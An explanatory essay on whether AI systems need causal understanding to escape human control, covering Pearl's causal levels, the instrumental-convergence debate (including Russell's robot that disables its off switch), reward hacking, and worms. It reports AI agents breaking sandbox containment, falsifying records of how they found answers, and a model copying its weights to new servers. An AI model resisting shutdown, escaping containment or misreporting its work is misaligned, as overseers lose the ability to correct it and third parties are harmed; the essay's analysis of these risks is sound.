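# Does an AI System Need Causal Understanding to Escape Human Control?

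## The claim and the terms it rests on

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on very large amounts of text. Developers increasingly run these models as AI agents, which work in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line and take many steps towards a task with little human input. Some researchers think people could lose control of these agents. Others think this fear is mistaken because the agents match patterns and carry out instructions, and so have no aims that could bring them into conflict with anyone. Since July 2026, the two sides have had a concrete case to argue about, in which agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

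Much of the sceptical case depends on causal understanding. This is the ability to predict what would happen if somebody changed something, as opposed to knowing what usually occurs together. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Current AI systems lack causal understanding.
2. A system without causal understanding has no goals of its own.
3. A system without goals of its own cannot meaningfully escape or cause a loss of control.
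4. Therefore current AI systems cannot meaningfully escape or cause a loss of control.

This argument is a reconstruction from the views of three people, none of whom makes it in full. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made the best-known case for premise 1, and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus hold versions of it. LeCun's remarks on planning come closest to premise 2, and his remarks on the incidents of 2026 come closest to premise 3. Pearl and LeCun both draw warnings from their views that are hard to reconcile with the argument's conclusion.

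The argument is valid only if its terms keep the same meaning throughout. A system might be unable to work out the effect of a new drug from hospital records and still predict correctly that deleting a file removes it. If premise 1 is true because the system can't work out the drug's effect, but premise 2 is true only of systems that can't predict what deleting a file does, then both premises can be true and the conclusion still doesn't follow.

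Each premise can also be false while the other two are true. Premise 1 is false if a system can predict the effects of its actions in even one domain that matters, such as a computer network. Premise 2 is false if something without causal understanding still steers towards outcomes. A bacterium moves towards sugar, and an observer can predict its path well by treating sugar as its goal, though nobody supposes that it reasons about cause and effect. Premise 3 is false if a program with no goals escapes human control and remains outside it, as computer worms have done. None of this would prove the conclusion false, since a system that understands cause and effect well might still be easy to switch off.

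Some sceptical views do not depend on any of the three premises. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts of evidence published before December 2025, people who find catastrophic outcomes implausible argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios and treats that finding as a reason to keep monitoring the abilities that could lead to them.

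### Pearl's three levels

The case for premise 1 starts from *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018), which sorts questions into three levels.

The level of association concerns what we can infer from one observation about another. It uses P(y|x), the probability of y given that we observe x. The level of intervention concerns what happens if we act. It uses P(y|do(x)), the probability of y given that somebody sets X to x from outside. The level of counterfactuals concerns what would have happened had things gone differently. It uses P(y_x|x′,y′), the probability that y would have occurred had X been x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred.

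A barometer shows the difference between observing and acting. Pearl used the instrument in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) to complain that ordinary algebra has no way to write that the storm moves the barometer and the barometer does not move the storm. Let x be a low reading, y a storm, and z the air pressure, which affects both. Then:

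P(y|x) = Σ_z P(y|z) · P(z|x)

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|z) · P(z) = P(y)

In the first line, seeing a low reading changes our estimate of the pressure, and therefore our estimate of the chance of a storm. In the second line, somebody has pushed the needle down by hand. Its position is no longer evidence of the pressure, so we use the ordinary probabilities P(z) for the pressure, and the chance of a storm is unchanged.

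Suppose, using invented numbers, that pressure is low on 20% of days. A storm follows 70% of low-pressure days and 5% of other days. The barometer reads low on 95% of low-pressure days and, by error, on 5% of other days. The chance of a storm after a low reading is then 59%, but if someone pushes the needle down, the chance stays at 18%, the average across all days.

An observer who has only the daily record of readings and storms cannot distinguish the true account from one in which low needles cause storms, however many days the record covers. If low needles did cause storms, pushing the needle down would raise the chance of a storm to 59%. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) states the general point that information at one level underdetermines the levels above it. Similarly, a randomised drug trial provides knowledge of interventions, but it cannot settle whether a particular patient who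 took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it, because nobody can rerun that patient's illness.

Pearl concluded that systems which learn by fitting functions to data stay at the level of association, no matter how much data they have or how complex the function is. He told Quanta Magazine that the achievements of deep learning amount to "just curve fitting", though he was impressed by how many problems curve fitting had solved. He inferred from this that a machine trained in one environment cannot be relied on when conditions change (distribution shift) unless it has a causal model, a representation of what influences what.

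The mathematics is sound, but it applies only to a learner whose data are passive observations. A learner could overcome this limit by acting and recording the results, or by reading what people who understand the causes have written. Language models learn from such writing on an enormous scale. Pearl told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he had had to reconsider his proof because text can contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. In his test case, two riflemen in a firing squad shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal, and the question is whether the prisoner would be alive if the first rifleman had held his fire. After some digressions and repeated prompting, ChatGPT answered that the second rifleman's shot would have killed him anyway, and correctly identified this as overdetermination.

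Pearl did not give up premise 1 altogether. He told Mackenzie that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own, and that somebody who moved on to a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure would have to prompt it again from scratch. That prediction is testable, and it concerned the models of 2023. A blog post, *scaling wont get you to agi* (2026), relayed a report that Pearl still expects no amount of scaling to remove the limits, because language models see only doctors' interpretations of hospital data, never the raw data. This objection seems weaker than the one about inoculations, because the causal information is in the doctors' interpretations, as Pearl himself had pointed out. A commenter in the forum thread *at 87 pearl is still able to change his mind* went further, arguing that a model can pick up people's causal reasoning along with their knowledge by imitating them,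 without having run any experiments during training.

### World models, planning and goals

LeCun approaches premise 1 from engineering. As he explained to Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a system's world model takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state, which makes it a causal model. A system with a world model can set a target state and search for a sequence of actions that leads to it. LeCun says a "pure" language model does no such search. The Chinese-language financial news site 鉅亨網, in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步*, illustrates his criticism with the question of whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, overlooking that the car has to be there too. LeCun argues that even when a language model fluently describes the consequences of an action, it is reproducing patterns of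 language about consequences.

The Indian Express' *‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun calls AGI overrated* reports the closest he came to premise 2. At Davos, he asked how a system can plan a sequence of actions if it cannot predict what they will do. His question is about planning, and the reconstruction adds the step from planning to goals. That step has some force, because an instrumental goal is something sought to help reach another goal. A system that works out for itself that a password would help must make a causal connection between having the password and finishing the task.

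Still, a goal may not require a plan. Researchers usually call behaviour goal-directed when they can predict it well by assuming that the system picks actions for the outcomes they bring about. The bacterium's behaviour meets that test. So premise 2 is close to true by definition if a goal has to be something the system plans for, but doubtful if steadily steering towards an outcome is enough. The phrase "of its own" is also ambiguous. It might mean that nobody assigned the goal, that the system would keep pursuing it against orders, or merely that the system's behaviour reveals it.

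Marcus has a stricter standard for causal understanding than LeCun does. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he writes that a world model needs explicit, structured and directly retrievable knowledge of causality, time, objects and much else, and he dismisses what LeCun is building as one more opaque neural network. By Marcus's standard, a system could consistently predict the results of its actions and still have no world model. Their disagreement shows that premise 1 can be read as a claim about what a system can do or about how it stores what it knows. For questions of control, ability matters first, because an agent that reliably predicts which command will open a locked server can open it, however it stores that knowledge. Storage matters indirectly, if Pearl is right that only a proper causal model carries over to situations unlike the training data.

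Neither LeCun nor Pearl finds the lack of causal understanding reassuring. In an interview reported by 鉅亨網, LeCun called language models inherently unsafe and said that nobody can guarantee what they will do as agents, mentioning coding agents that had wiped hard drives by mistake. An agent that cannot foresee the effects of a command has no way to avoid the bad ones. Pearl worries about later machines. He expects robots to reason counterfactually one day, telling each other "you should have passed me the ball", and he told Mackenzie that a sufficiently powerful system might try dominating the world and find that it liked it. He also wondered whether ChatGPT's stupidity was a blessing. This is close to the sceptical argument, but Pearl hopes only that the lack of understanding will delay the danger.

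### How a language model becomes an agent

The phrase "only executes instructions" is a claim about how developers build these systems, and one can check it against the process.

In pre-training, developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples. The network consists of simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections are its weights. Whenever the network predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been better. The network learns tasks from this data, and no engineer writes rules for grammar, chemistry or programming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, in which people write the instructions by hand.

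In post-training, developers may then show the model good answers to imitate. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Scoring can be automatic for mathematics and code, since a computer can run the program to check whether it works. When success depends on a long series of steps, the algorithm has to work out how much credit to give each earlier step, much as a chess program learns which of its moves led to a win. Many developers also train models to write out intermediate working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act.

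Developers turn a model into an agent by surrounding it with software called scaffolding. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that crashes. The scaffolding passes the request to the model with a list of tools. The model produces a command, the scaffolding runs it and adds the output to the model's input, and the model then produces another command. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a limit.

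A processor executes its instructions exactly, but this is no reassurance, because a processor running a virus does the same. A user's instruction to an AI system, by contrast, names a result and leaves the steps open, and those steps depend on what training has put into the system's weights. Reinforcement learning rewards any route to a high score, so an agent that is rewarded when a program passes its tests can get the reward by repairing the program or by weakening the tests. Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate.

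Training can also instil a different aim from the one intended. In another experiment from the same survey, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place. This is the same kind of problem as the barometer. The coin and the place always occurred together during training, so the agent would have earned the same reward whether it sought the coin or the place. The researchers could tell which it sought only by intervening to move the coin.

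Reinforcement learning also bears on premise 1, because a system that acts and sees the result is no longer a passive observer. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places one of its simplest forms, a program that repeatedly chooses among options and sees the payoff of each choice, at the level of intervention. Pearl put reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". He explained that a chess program can learn by trial that one move wins more often than another, but without a causal model it can infer nothing about a move it has never tried, or about the joint effect of two actions it has tried only separately. LeCun grants that systems which generate many candidate answers and select the best perform a primitive kind of search, and he no longer counts them as pure language models. The claims that Pearl and LeCun made about learning from text or data alone therefore apply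 only partly to today's agents.

### Three senses of escape

Premise 3 says that a system without goals cannot "escape", and the word covers at least three different events.

A containment failure occurs when a program affects something beyond the boundary set for it, whether through an attack, a wrong setting or an accident. Developers commonly test agents in a sandbox, a closed software environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside. If an agent finds an opening and sends commands to a stranger's server, its effects have escaped the sandbox, even though the model itself still runs on the same machines.

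A program may also copy itself elsewhere, which for a language model means moving its weights to other hardware and running them there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites at least one laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied to new servers what the researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights. Models tested up to late 2025 could not reliably complete other necessary steps, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers.

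Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably stop or correct an AI system. It comes in degrees, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for severe cases, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, notes that some other definitions implicitly include failures already occurring in current systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that control would probably be lost gradually.

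These events can happen separately. An agent can break into an outside server and still be stopped when an operator ends its process. A copied model may be stored on a disk that the disk's owner can erase. Conversely, a system may stay on its assigned machines yet be impossible to stop in practice, because a hospital or a bank depends on it too heavily to switch it off.

For severe loss of control, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. It defines the capabilities only by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about consciousness or inner experience. Premise 3 bears most directly on propensity. According to the survey, the systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities. This is a different reason for reassurance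 than a lack of goals, and it could stop being true as systems improve.

In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun told Forlini (2026) that the agents in the recent incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were leaky and badly designed. He called the incidents totally preventable. He thus denies that the agents had aims beyond their orders but concedes that they got out. Premise 3 allows for this concession because it includes the word "meaningfully", which can be read in two ways. If a meaningful escape is one that the system intends, the premise is true by definition and gives no protection to anyone whose server an agent breaks into. If it is one with serious consequences that people cannot readily undo, the premise is a factual claim about what programs without goals can do.

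## Whether losing control of a machine requires the machine to have goals

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that machines are safe because they only carry out instructions. He denied that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. He also denied that, if this were true, people could always step in and change what the machine does.

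Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program that learned from its games. The simplest checkers programs scored each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each with a fixed weight. The learning program also paused from time to time to work out which weights best fitted the games won as opposed to lost, then played on with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener wrote that such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

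This is a modest kind of escape, since the programmer could still turn the machine off and losing at checkers does no harm. But even after writing all its instructions, the programmer could not foresee the machine's moves.

Wiener's more serious examples involve a machine that does exactly what its owner specified. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained for nuclear war on war games may win on points and sacrifice the country if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants. Wiener compared these machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

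An off switch helps only if the person holding it knows when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient who cannot stand up because his muscles, though they work, send back no information about where his limbs are. A machine that works faster than people can follow puts its operators in that position. Wiener concluded that if we cannot interfere efficiently once the machine has started, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want.

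The bottle factory understands nothing about bottles or bankruptcy, and it might have stopped if it had. Its lack of understanding is therefore the source of the danger, rather than a protection as in the sceptical argument. However, the factory does have a purpose given by its owner. Wiener's examples therefore count against premise 3 if "goals of its own" means goals that nobody assigned, but they don't show what a machine without any goal could do.

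The same distinction has come up in the argument over the Hugging Face breach. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* defines real agency as the capacity to originate one's own ends. It denies that the agents had this capacity and says that around 1,200 of them broke containment to serve an assigned goal. In The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum similarly said that an artifact has no purposes independent of its developers' choices. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that the agents did pursue goals nobody had specified. If Dignum is right, the breach happened without unassigned goals, so a containment failure does not require them.

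Wiener's factory would not resist its owner once he reached the switch. Wiener did suspect that more capable machines would be harder to command. He pointed out that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. However, he did not explain how a machine with an ordinary task would come to resist.

### The coffee robot

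The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI system with a harmless goal may still do harm, because some intermediate steps help with almost any goal. He called the resulting tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a talk whose transcript appeared as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. It will try to stop people from turning it off, because then it would play no more chess, and it will try to break into other machines, because more computers would help it play better.

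In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's level of intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be, a final goal being one that the agent seeks for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek some of the same instrumental goals. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even an agent that does not value survival for its own sake has a reason to survive if its goal extends into the future and it might advance that goal by continuing to exist.

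Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the shortest version in a Facebook thread of 2019, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He described a toy Markov decision process, a formal model of a task that consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and rewards. In steps:

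1. The robot chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, and its only reward comes from fetching the coffee.
2. There is some probability, however small, that a human will switch the robot off first.
3. If the human switches the robot off, it does not fetch the coffee.
4. The robot has a button that switches off the human.
5. Therefore the best policy for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button.

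Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the robot off with probability p. A robot that leaves the button alone has an expected payoff of 1 − p. To see what the conclusion depends on, we can add a penalty c for pressing the button, which Russell's model leaves out. A robot that presses it has an expected payoff of 1 − c, so it does better by pressing whenever c is less than p. If p is 1 in 100, for example, the robot will press the button unless the penalty is at least a hundredth of the coffee's value. In Russell's model c is 0, so any chance of being switched off makes pressing the better choice.

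The calculation does not involve fear, hatred or a wish for power. The conclusion follows from the five steps, as Russell insisted, but whether a real machine would behave this way depends on whether it satisfies them.

### The causal belief in the argument

Steps 3 and 4 are about the effects of interventions. In Pearl's notation, the robot must represent something like:

P(coffee | do(robot off)) = 0

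P(robot off | do(press button)) = 0

To plan against its off switch, the robot needs to predict what would happen if someone switched it off. A record of what usually occurs together would not be enough. Suppose the robot had been off only on public holidays, when the office was closed and nobody wanted coffee. Its data would show no coffee on those days, whether or not switching it off would prevent coffee on a working day.

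Proponents of the argument say this themselves. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) made it an explicit condition that the system believes "being turned off means that you play no chess". When he explained in his talk why a system would want to make its own goals clear, he assumed that it could model the future effects of its actions, at least to some extent. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and says that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise what would help them.

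A system that cannot predict the effect of being switched off cannot work out that it should avoid it, which supports the sceptic's case. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) argues against Omohundro that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside its search space. That is correct for an ordinary chess program, which compares positions on a board. None of those positions represents a person reaching for the plug, and none of its moves would stop that person. But Omohundro's warning was about systems that grow powerful through learning and self-improvement, and a chess program does not become such a system by getting better at chess.

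The gain is limited, though, because the belief is simple. Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it, and a language model could pick it up from text. Premise 1 blocks this argument only if it means that AI systems lack even causal knowledge this simple.

A robot could also learn to press the button without any such belief. Suppose its developers train it by trial and error in an office where the button is within reach. In some attempts it presses the button by chance, and those attempts end in coffee slightly more often. Reinforcement learning would then make pressing more likely, whether or not the robot represents why pressing helps. The habit might fail in an office where the switch worked differently, but a robot that had worked out why the button helps could look for another way to stop the human.

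Part of premise 2 therefore holds. Under any formal definition of an agent, a system that reasons its way to an instrumental goal in a new situation needs a correct causal belief about that situation. But a system can be given its final goal, or learn its behaviour through reward, without having that belief.

### Whether someone has to build the drives in

Russell was responding to *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an essay in Scientific American by LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They wrote that intelligence does not generate that drive "any more than horns do". LeCun had earlier told the BBC that robots would not be built with human drives such as hunger, power and self-preservation. On this view, a machine would seek power only if somebody built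 the desire into it.

The coffee robot is a direct counterexample, because its designer gives it no goal except getting coffee. LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people are clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". His claim is now that competent designers would not let a drive for self-preservation do harm, so he no longer needs to deny that such a drive can arise from another goal.

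He gave several reasons for confidence. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to protect itself. Designers can put safeguards into the objective and add new ones when problems appear. Even a superintelligent machine can be physically attacked, and a second machine with similar computing power, built only to neutralise it, would win because specialised machines beat general ones.

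The first reason depends on how the designer writes the objective. Bostrom considered an agent with the apparently modest goal of making 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has no better use for its time, it never has a reason to stop. To stop, a coffee robot would need an objective that lets it treat the job as finished.

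Safeguards work by raising c. A heavy penalty for harming people would make c far too high for the machine to press Russell's button, but the penalty would also have to cover other ways of preventing shutdown. Zador argued that killing people was an unlikely solution and suggested that an omnipotent robot could instead put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is also an outcome to avoid. Richard Mallah, another participant, said that there are too many such caveats to add each one to an objective. Safeguards against harmful outcomes also work only if the machine can predict which of its actions cause them, so a lack of causal understanding would weaken both the threat and LeCun's safeguards.

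Zador questioned whether switching off the human would be optimal. He argued that people would retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, so a robot that was not omnipotent would be taking a considerable risk. In the terms used above, he thought that c was usually larger than p. Russell replied that the action is optimal by construction in his model, which is true but leaves Zador's question open. Bostrom himself allows that agents facing rivals of similar power, or lacking cheap technology, may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, TurnTrout complains that nobody in the thread saw that they should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given the environment and the objectives an agent might have.

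LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones, citing as evidence that non-social animals such as orangutans do not seek to dominate. This may be true of animals, but it doesn't apply to a planner like the coffee robot, because avoiding being switched off is worth exactly as much to it as the coffee it would otherwise lose.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether people can correct a bad objective in time. LeCun pointed out that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks when problems appeared. Russell took this as proof of his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system connected to billions of people. LeCun thought machines would be easier to correct than companies, because people can change a machine's objective directly. Bostrom's list casts doubt on this, because an agent that can foresee a change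 to its final goals has a reason to prevent it. Facebook does not face this problem with a ranking algorithm that cannot represent its own replacement, so here too LeCun's optimism is best justified for systems with little understanding.

LeCun suggested that if machines became too clever for people to set their objectives, equally powerful machines could do it. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces outputs and another judges them. Bengio replied that learned judges tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a fixed judge ends up producing a single kind of output. He summed up the debate as being about whether people can handle the gap between the objectives they write and what they want. He guessed that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, and that Russell was not, given the stakes.

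LeCun also argued in his defence that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous, because developers trained each one in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carried out its task without regard to that objective. He said nobody had a good design for a machine that could devise new strategies for an objective in the real world. This was a reasonable description of most systems in 2019. It fits less well for an agent that tries a command, reads the error and chooses another, although the model's weights stay fixed while it does so.

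LeCun has kept both defences. The Decoder reports that he said doomsday scenarios are exaggerated, danger arises only if systems become autonomous, and the morality of future machines will depend on the goals and guardrails people define for them. In October 2026 he told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, he worries more that large technology companies will shape regulation to protect themselves from new competitors.

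LeCun's explanation of the 2026 incidents is hard to reconcile with one of these defences. In 2019 he compared an AI system without safeguards to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to build one. If the sandboxes were as leaky as he told Forlini, a leading developer ran its agents with poor safeguards. LeCun could answer that developers would take more care with a superintelligent machine, but the incidents do not support that prediction about how institutions would behave.

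The planning systems LeCun described to Manyika would also meet the conditions of Russell's argument more fully than language models do. If such a system's world model included its off switch, the system could predict that being switched off would keep it from reaching its target. LeCun cannot appeal to premise 1 for such a system, and the case for its safety depends entirely on the objectives and guardrails people give it.

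### Understanding an order and being moved by it

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that stories in which a machine causes disaster by obeying instructions are self-refuting, because the machine must be brilliant enough to overpower humanity yet make elementary mistakes about what people meant. In his view, intelligence includes working out what a speaker intends and balancing one aim against another.

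This is a good objection to one reading of Wiener. The bottle factory overproduces because it cannot know what its owner wants, and a superhuman machine would know. The objection is much less reassuring about a machine of middling ability, which might be able to break into a server and still misjudge what its user would approve of. It is also hard to combine with premise 1, because Pinker's case for safety relies on the machine understanding people well, while the sceptical argument relies on it understanding very little.

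The usual reply is that an agent can know what somebody meant without being moved by it. A tax lawyer may know exactly what a legislature intended and still use a loophole for a client. Bostrom finds support for this in David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without some desire, but he adds that his thesis does not depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

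Pinker cannot easily reject this reply, because elsewhere in the chapter he also separates goals from intelligence. He says that a clever machine would therefore have no particular reason to want to conquer anyone. By the same reasoning, intelligence alone would not make a machine want to do what people meant, so somebody has to give it that goal.

Developers train language models to follow instructions as people intend them, and a model trained successfully in this way would use its understanding to obey. But training rewards whatever scores well, which may not be what people intended. According to Social Europe, the agents in the Hugging Face incident expected a scorer to mark them down for cheating, so they tried to falsify the record of how they had found their answers. If that is right, they had a fair idea of what the evaluators wanted and acted against it.

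Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a related objection in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?* (2022). The standard argument for existential risk, as they describe it, has two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it. The second is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. They argue that the first premise requires general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, while the second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which finds means to given goals. The argument is therefore invalid if "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, and at least one premise is false if it doesn't.

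The mathematician Olle Häggström defended the standard argument in *AI, Orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon Instrumental vs General Intelligence Distinction* (2021). One defence is to use the instrumental notion of intelligence in both premises, as Bostrom's definition allows. Breaking into computers, persuading people and acquiring money are all problems of finding means to ends, so it is unclear why taking control would need anything more.

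A machine that can reflect on its goals has to judge them by some standard. If it uses its present goals as the standard, it will normally conclude that keeping those goals is the best way to achieve them. It could still discuss ethics fluently and predict what people would object to, because both abilities would help it deal with people.

Müller and Cannon are still right that, in people, the ability to cope with almost any situation comes with the ability to reconsider what one is doing and why. A definition cannot show that a machine would have the first ability without the second. But their conclusion gives little support to premise 3, because they accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and deny only that superintelligence would be the reason.

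### Tools and agents

If the danger comes from machines that pursue goals, one remedy is to build machines that only answer questions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of an organisation that worked on risks from advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but does not drive the car. He distinguished an agent, which calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then carries it out, from a tool, which makes the same calculation but shows the user the action, its probable effects and the alternatives.

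Karnofsky's tool needs causal understanding, perhaps a great deal, because it has to predict the results of actions that nobody has taken yet. But it does not act on those predictions, so causal understanding is not sufficient for having goals, even if some goals require it. A planner that could describe in detail how to stop people from switching it off would be harmless in this respect if neither it nor the user acted on the description.

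That depends on the user being able to judge the advice. Wiener warned that people may not understand how a machine reached its result until long after it has finished the task. A person who approves plans too complicated to check, or too urgent to think about, exercises little control. The tool may also be wrong about what a plan would cause, and then its explanation will mislead even a careful user.

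The essayist Gwern Branwen made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that people will choose agents even if tools are safer, because agents are more useful. A tool has to wait for a person to read and approve each step, so he expected a competitor that lets its system act to be faster and cheaper. He also argued that agents would become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time will learn more than one that has to work with what it is given.

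The second reason is stronger if Pearl is right about the limits of passive data, because developers who want a tool to give good advice about interventions then have a reason to let it, or some other system, intervene. They could run those experiments in a simulation or have people carry them out, but they would lose some of the speed and realism that made letting a system act attractive.

Branwen's argument establishes a pressure to turn tools into agents, though regulators or cautious companies might resist it. Turning a language model into an agent takes little engineering. A chatbot that suggests a command and leaves the user to run it is close to Karnofsky's tool, but it becomes an agent when a developer adds scaffolding that runs the commands. A user who pastes each suggested command into a terminal without reading it produces the same effect without scaffolding.

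## Worms and trading programs: control lost without any understanding

Ordinary software is a test case for premise 3, the claim that a system without goals of its own cannot meaningfully escape or cause a loss of control. Worms (programs that copy themselves between computers) and automatic trading programs have both done damage that nobody could stop in time. People wrote all the instructions in these programs by hand. None of the programs learned anything or could predict what would happen if somebody changed its surroundings.

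### The Morris worm

In the autumn of 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, designed a worm to spread widely without attracting attention. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's judgment on his appeal against a criminal conviction, he wanted to demonstrate how poor the security of computer networks was. The worm would use little computing time and die whenever its host computer shut down, which typically happened every week or two.

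Several copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so Morris programmed the worm to check whether a computer already held a copy. He foresaw that programmers might protect their machines by making them falsely answer "yes", so he had the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes".

Morris underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, the computer scientist Eugene Spafford (1991) gives a slightly different version of the rule, in which one worm in seven never looked for other copies. He also mentions that a computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempted infections in seven and a half hours. If every attempt had succeeded, either version of the rule would have left about 32 extra copies running, and they would have built up too fast for a restart every week or two to control.

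Morris released the worm on 2 November and soon saw that it was spreading much faster than he had expected. He and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities slowed to a halt or crashed.

Nobody made an official count of the infected machines. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US government's auditors at the GAO, traces the usual figure of about 6,000 to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at MIT, which somebody then applied to all of the roughly 60,000 computers on the Internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

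Morris did the causal reasoning behind the worm. He predicted what programmers would do if they learned of his check, and he wrote the one-in-seven rule in response. The worm contained only the rule, which it kept applying on machines that were already failing under the load. A program that could predict the effect of one more copy might have stopped.

### Slammer and the time people need to respond

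On 25 January 2003, a worm known as Slammer or Sapphire attacked computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database software. The worm was 376 bytes long. Each copy chose Internet addresses at random and sent a single packet to each. If the packet reached a vulnerable machine, that machine began doing the same.

Earlier worms had opened a connection to each target and waited for a reply. Slammer didn't wait, so each copy could send packets as fast as its machine's Internet connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average. It was so fast partly because nothing it observed about the network affected which address it tried next, which also means that it did not even reach the level of association in Pearl's terms.

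Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Starting from one machine, and with nothing to slow it down, the number infected after t seconds would be:

N(t) = 2^(t/8.5)

This gives 133 machines after one minute, about 17,800 after two, and 75,000 after 2 minutes and 18 seconds. Moore and colleagues think the worm infected at least 75,000.

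Real growth slows as the worm wastes more of its packets on machines it has already infected. The standard way to allow for this is the logistic equation, in which K is the number of vulnerable machines:

dN/dt = (ln 2 / 8.5) · N · (1 − N/K)

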